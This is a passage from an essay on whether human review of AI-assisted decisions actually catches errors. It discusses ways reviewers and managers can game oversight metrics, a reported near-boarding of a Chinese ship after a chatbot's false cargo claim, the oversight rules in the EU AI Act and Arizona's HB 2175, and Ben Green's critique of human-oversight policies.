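| Share of planted errors caught | Reviewers warn each other about tests, or reject everything | New test cases, and correct recommendations among them |
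| Correct and incorrect overrides | Managers choose easy cases for the audit | An outside auditor who draws the sample at random |
| Evidence opened | Reviewers open a record and close it again | Questions about a fact that appears only in the record |
| Time per case | Reviewers leave a case on the screen while they do something else | Comparison with the share of planted errors they catch |
| Results by workload and hour | Managers run the tests when the queue is short | Tests spread in proportion to real cases |
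| Reviewer capacity | Managers count staff who spend half the day on other work | Records of the hours each person spends on reviews |

None of these protections is complete. Questions about the record, for example, take time from the next case, and reviewers may learn to search it for the answer instead of reading it. Reviewers have less reason to cheat when the organisation uses the results to fix the queue or the software than when it uses them to punish individuals.

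### The report that nearly led to a boarding

An organisation can also mistake a lucky catch for a reliable check. In September 2026, CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) reported that a false claim nearly led to a confrontation with China during the war with Iran that spring. According to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, which summarises CNN's reporting, an analyst at US Special Operations Command entered information about a Chinese ship's cargo into a chatbot. The chatbot combined public sources with classified intelligence and misidentified the cargo, and the resulting report claimed that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme.

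The analyst then used AI to format the findings as a standard intelligence report and circulated it. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and aircraft were already in the air when officials examined the report more closely and found the mistake.

The published accounts don't establish that this review was a required step. CNN's sources said the military had no single set of rules for verifying AI-generated information before acting on it. A Defense Department official told The Daily Beast (*Pentagon Pete’s AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*) that the department was committed to "rigorous verification of all intelligence inputs", but would not comment on specific reports. Neither statement explains why this review took place.

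The accounts also differ on who found the mistake. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* credits "more experienced analysts", and Townhall (2026) credits an analyst at Special Operations Command. The CNN reporter's post, which Townhall quotes, refers only to officials. The story relies on unnamed sources, and CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying.

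Whether the next false report is caught may depend on why someone took a second look at this one. A rule requiring someone to compare the claim with the original intelligence before any boarding might catch the next one too, but a check that depended on one officer's suspicion might not happen again. The official format probably made the claim harder to doubt, because military decision-makers are used to trusting reports that look like this and the format suggested that someone had already checked it.

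A single success also cannot show how many errors the process misses. One source said this was not an isolated case. To estimate the share of errors the process catches, the military would have to examine a sample of the AI-assisted reports that nobody questioned.

### What the EU and Arizona require

A law can require an organisation to appoint a reviewer, to have that person check each case, or to show that the checks catch errors. An organisation could meet the first requirement by listing a reviewer on its organisation chart, and the second by keeping a log that nobody can verify.

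Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems, including some used in medical devices, hiring and policing. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. Under Article 26, organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article requires a person to check every output.

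The rule for *remote biometric identification*, such as picking out a face in a crowd, is stricter. An organisation may not act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule doesn't cover systems that only confirm someone's claimed identity, such as those that compare a traveller's face with their passport. EU or national lawmakers can also waive the two-person rule for police, border, migration and asylum work if they consider it disproportionate. This exception is large because much of the demand for such systems comes from the police and border authorities.

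The word "separately" matters because a second reviewer who copies the first catches no extra errors. Suppose each reviewer wrongly confirms 20 per cent of false matches. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will confirm only 4 per cent, but if the second copies the first, both will confirm 20 per cent. Even reviewers who don't copy each other will probably both confirm more than 4 per cent, because some pairs of faces are hard for everyone. The Act requires the system's logs to identify the people who verified a match, but two names don't show that they worked independently.

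These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists directly, including biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Arizona's rule, House Bill 2175, took effect in July 2026. According to Knight, a medical director must individually review the denial and exercise independent medical judgement before a health insurer denies a claim or refuses to authorise treatment as medically unnecessary. The director may not rely solely on a recommendation from another source, but insurers can still use AI to gather information and recommend a decision.

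| Requirement | EU: high-risk systems in general | EU: remote biometric identification | Arizona: medical denials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appoint a reviewer | Yes | Yes, at least two | Yes, a medical director |
| Check each case before acting | No | Yes, with exceptions | Yes |
| Show that reviewers catch a minimum share of errors | No | No | Not in Knight's account |

The Arizona rule goes further than a duty to appoint someone, but it is hard to enforce case by case. A medical director with 38 seconds for each denial could glance at one test result, agree with the software and claim not to have relied on it alone. Regulators would be more likely to detect this from the number of denials per director than from any single signature. Similarly, European regulators could argue that overseeing a system "effectively" requires evidence of how many errors people catch. Article 14 sets no such test,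 so it is unclear how much evidence they will demand.

### Can a required reviewer make things worse?

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examined 41 policies and concluded that people are generally unable to provide the oversight these policies require. Its author, Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, argues that the requirement can then make a flawed system seem acceptable. A government agency can defend software that makes serious mistakes by pointing out that a person has the final say. If that person misses a mistake, the agency and the vendor, who should have expected such failures, can blame the reviewer.

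Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm and to show evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the case before the agency could adopt the system. This would put the burden of proof on the organisation that wants to use the software instead of on the people it affects. The experiments on approval prompts support requiring such evidence, because many people approved dangerous actions that they could have refused.

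A named reviewer can give affected people a remedy. A patient can't argue with a risk score, but can ask a doctor at the insurer to look again. For this to work, the doctor must meet the four conditions for effective oversight that Faas and colleagues cite: the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over one's own actions (which a very tired person may lack), and the intention to do the job properly. A reviewer who has 38 seconds per case or can't reverse a denial doesn't meet these conditions.

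An appeal also makes the check easier. The patient can supply a letter from their own doctor or point out a mistake in the record, which gives the reviewer independent evidence and a reason to examine the case closely. A reviewer who misses most errors in a queue of 667 cases might correct nearly all the errors that patients bring to them.

This is a good argument for having reviewers with time and authority, but it doesn't answer Green's objection to treating them as proof that a system is safe. Suppose an insurer wrongly denies 100 claims, ten of the patients appeal, and the reviewer corrects nine of those ten denials. The insurer could truthfully report that it corrected 90 per cent of the wrong denials that patients appealed, while 91 patients would still go without the cover they were owed.
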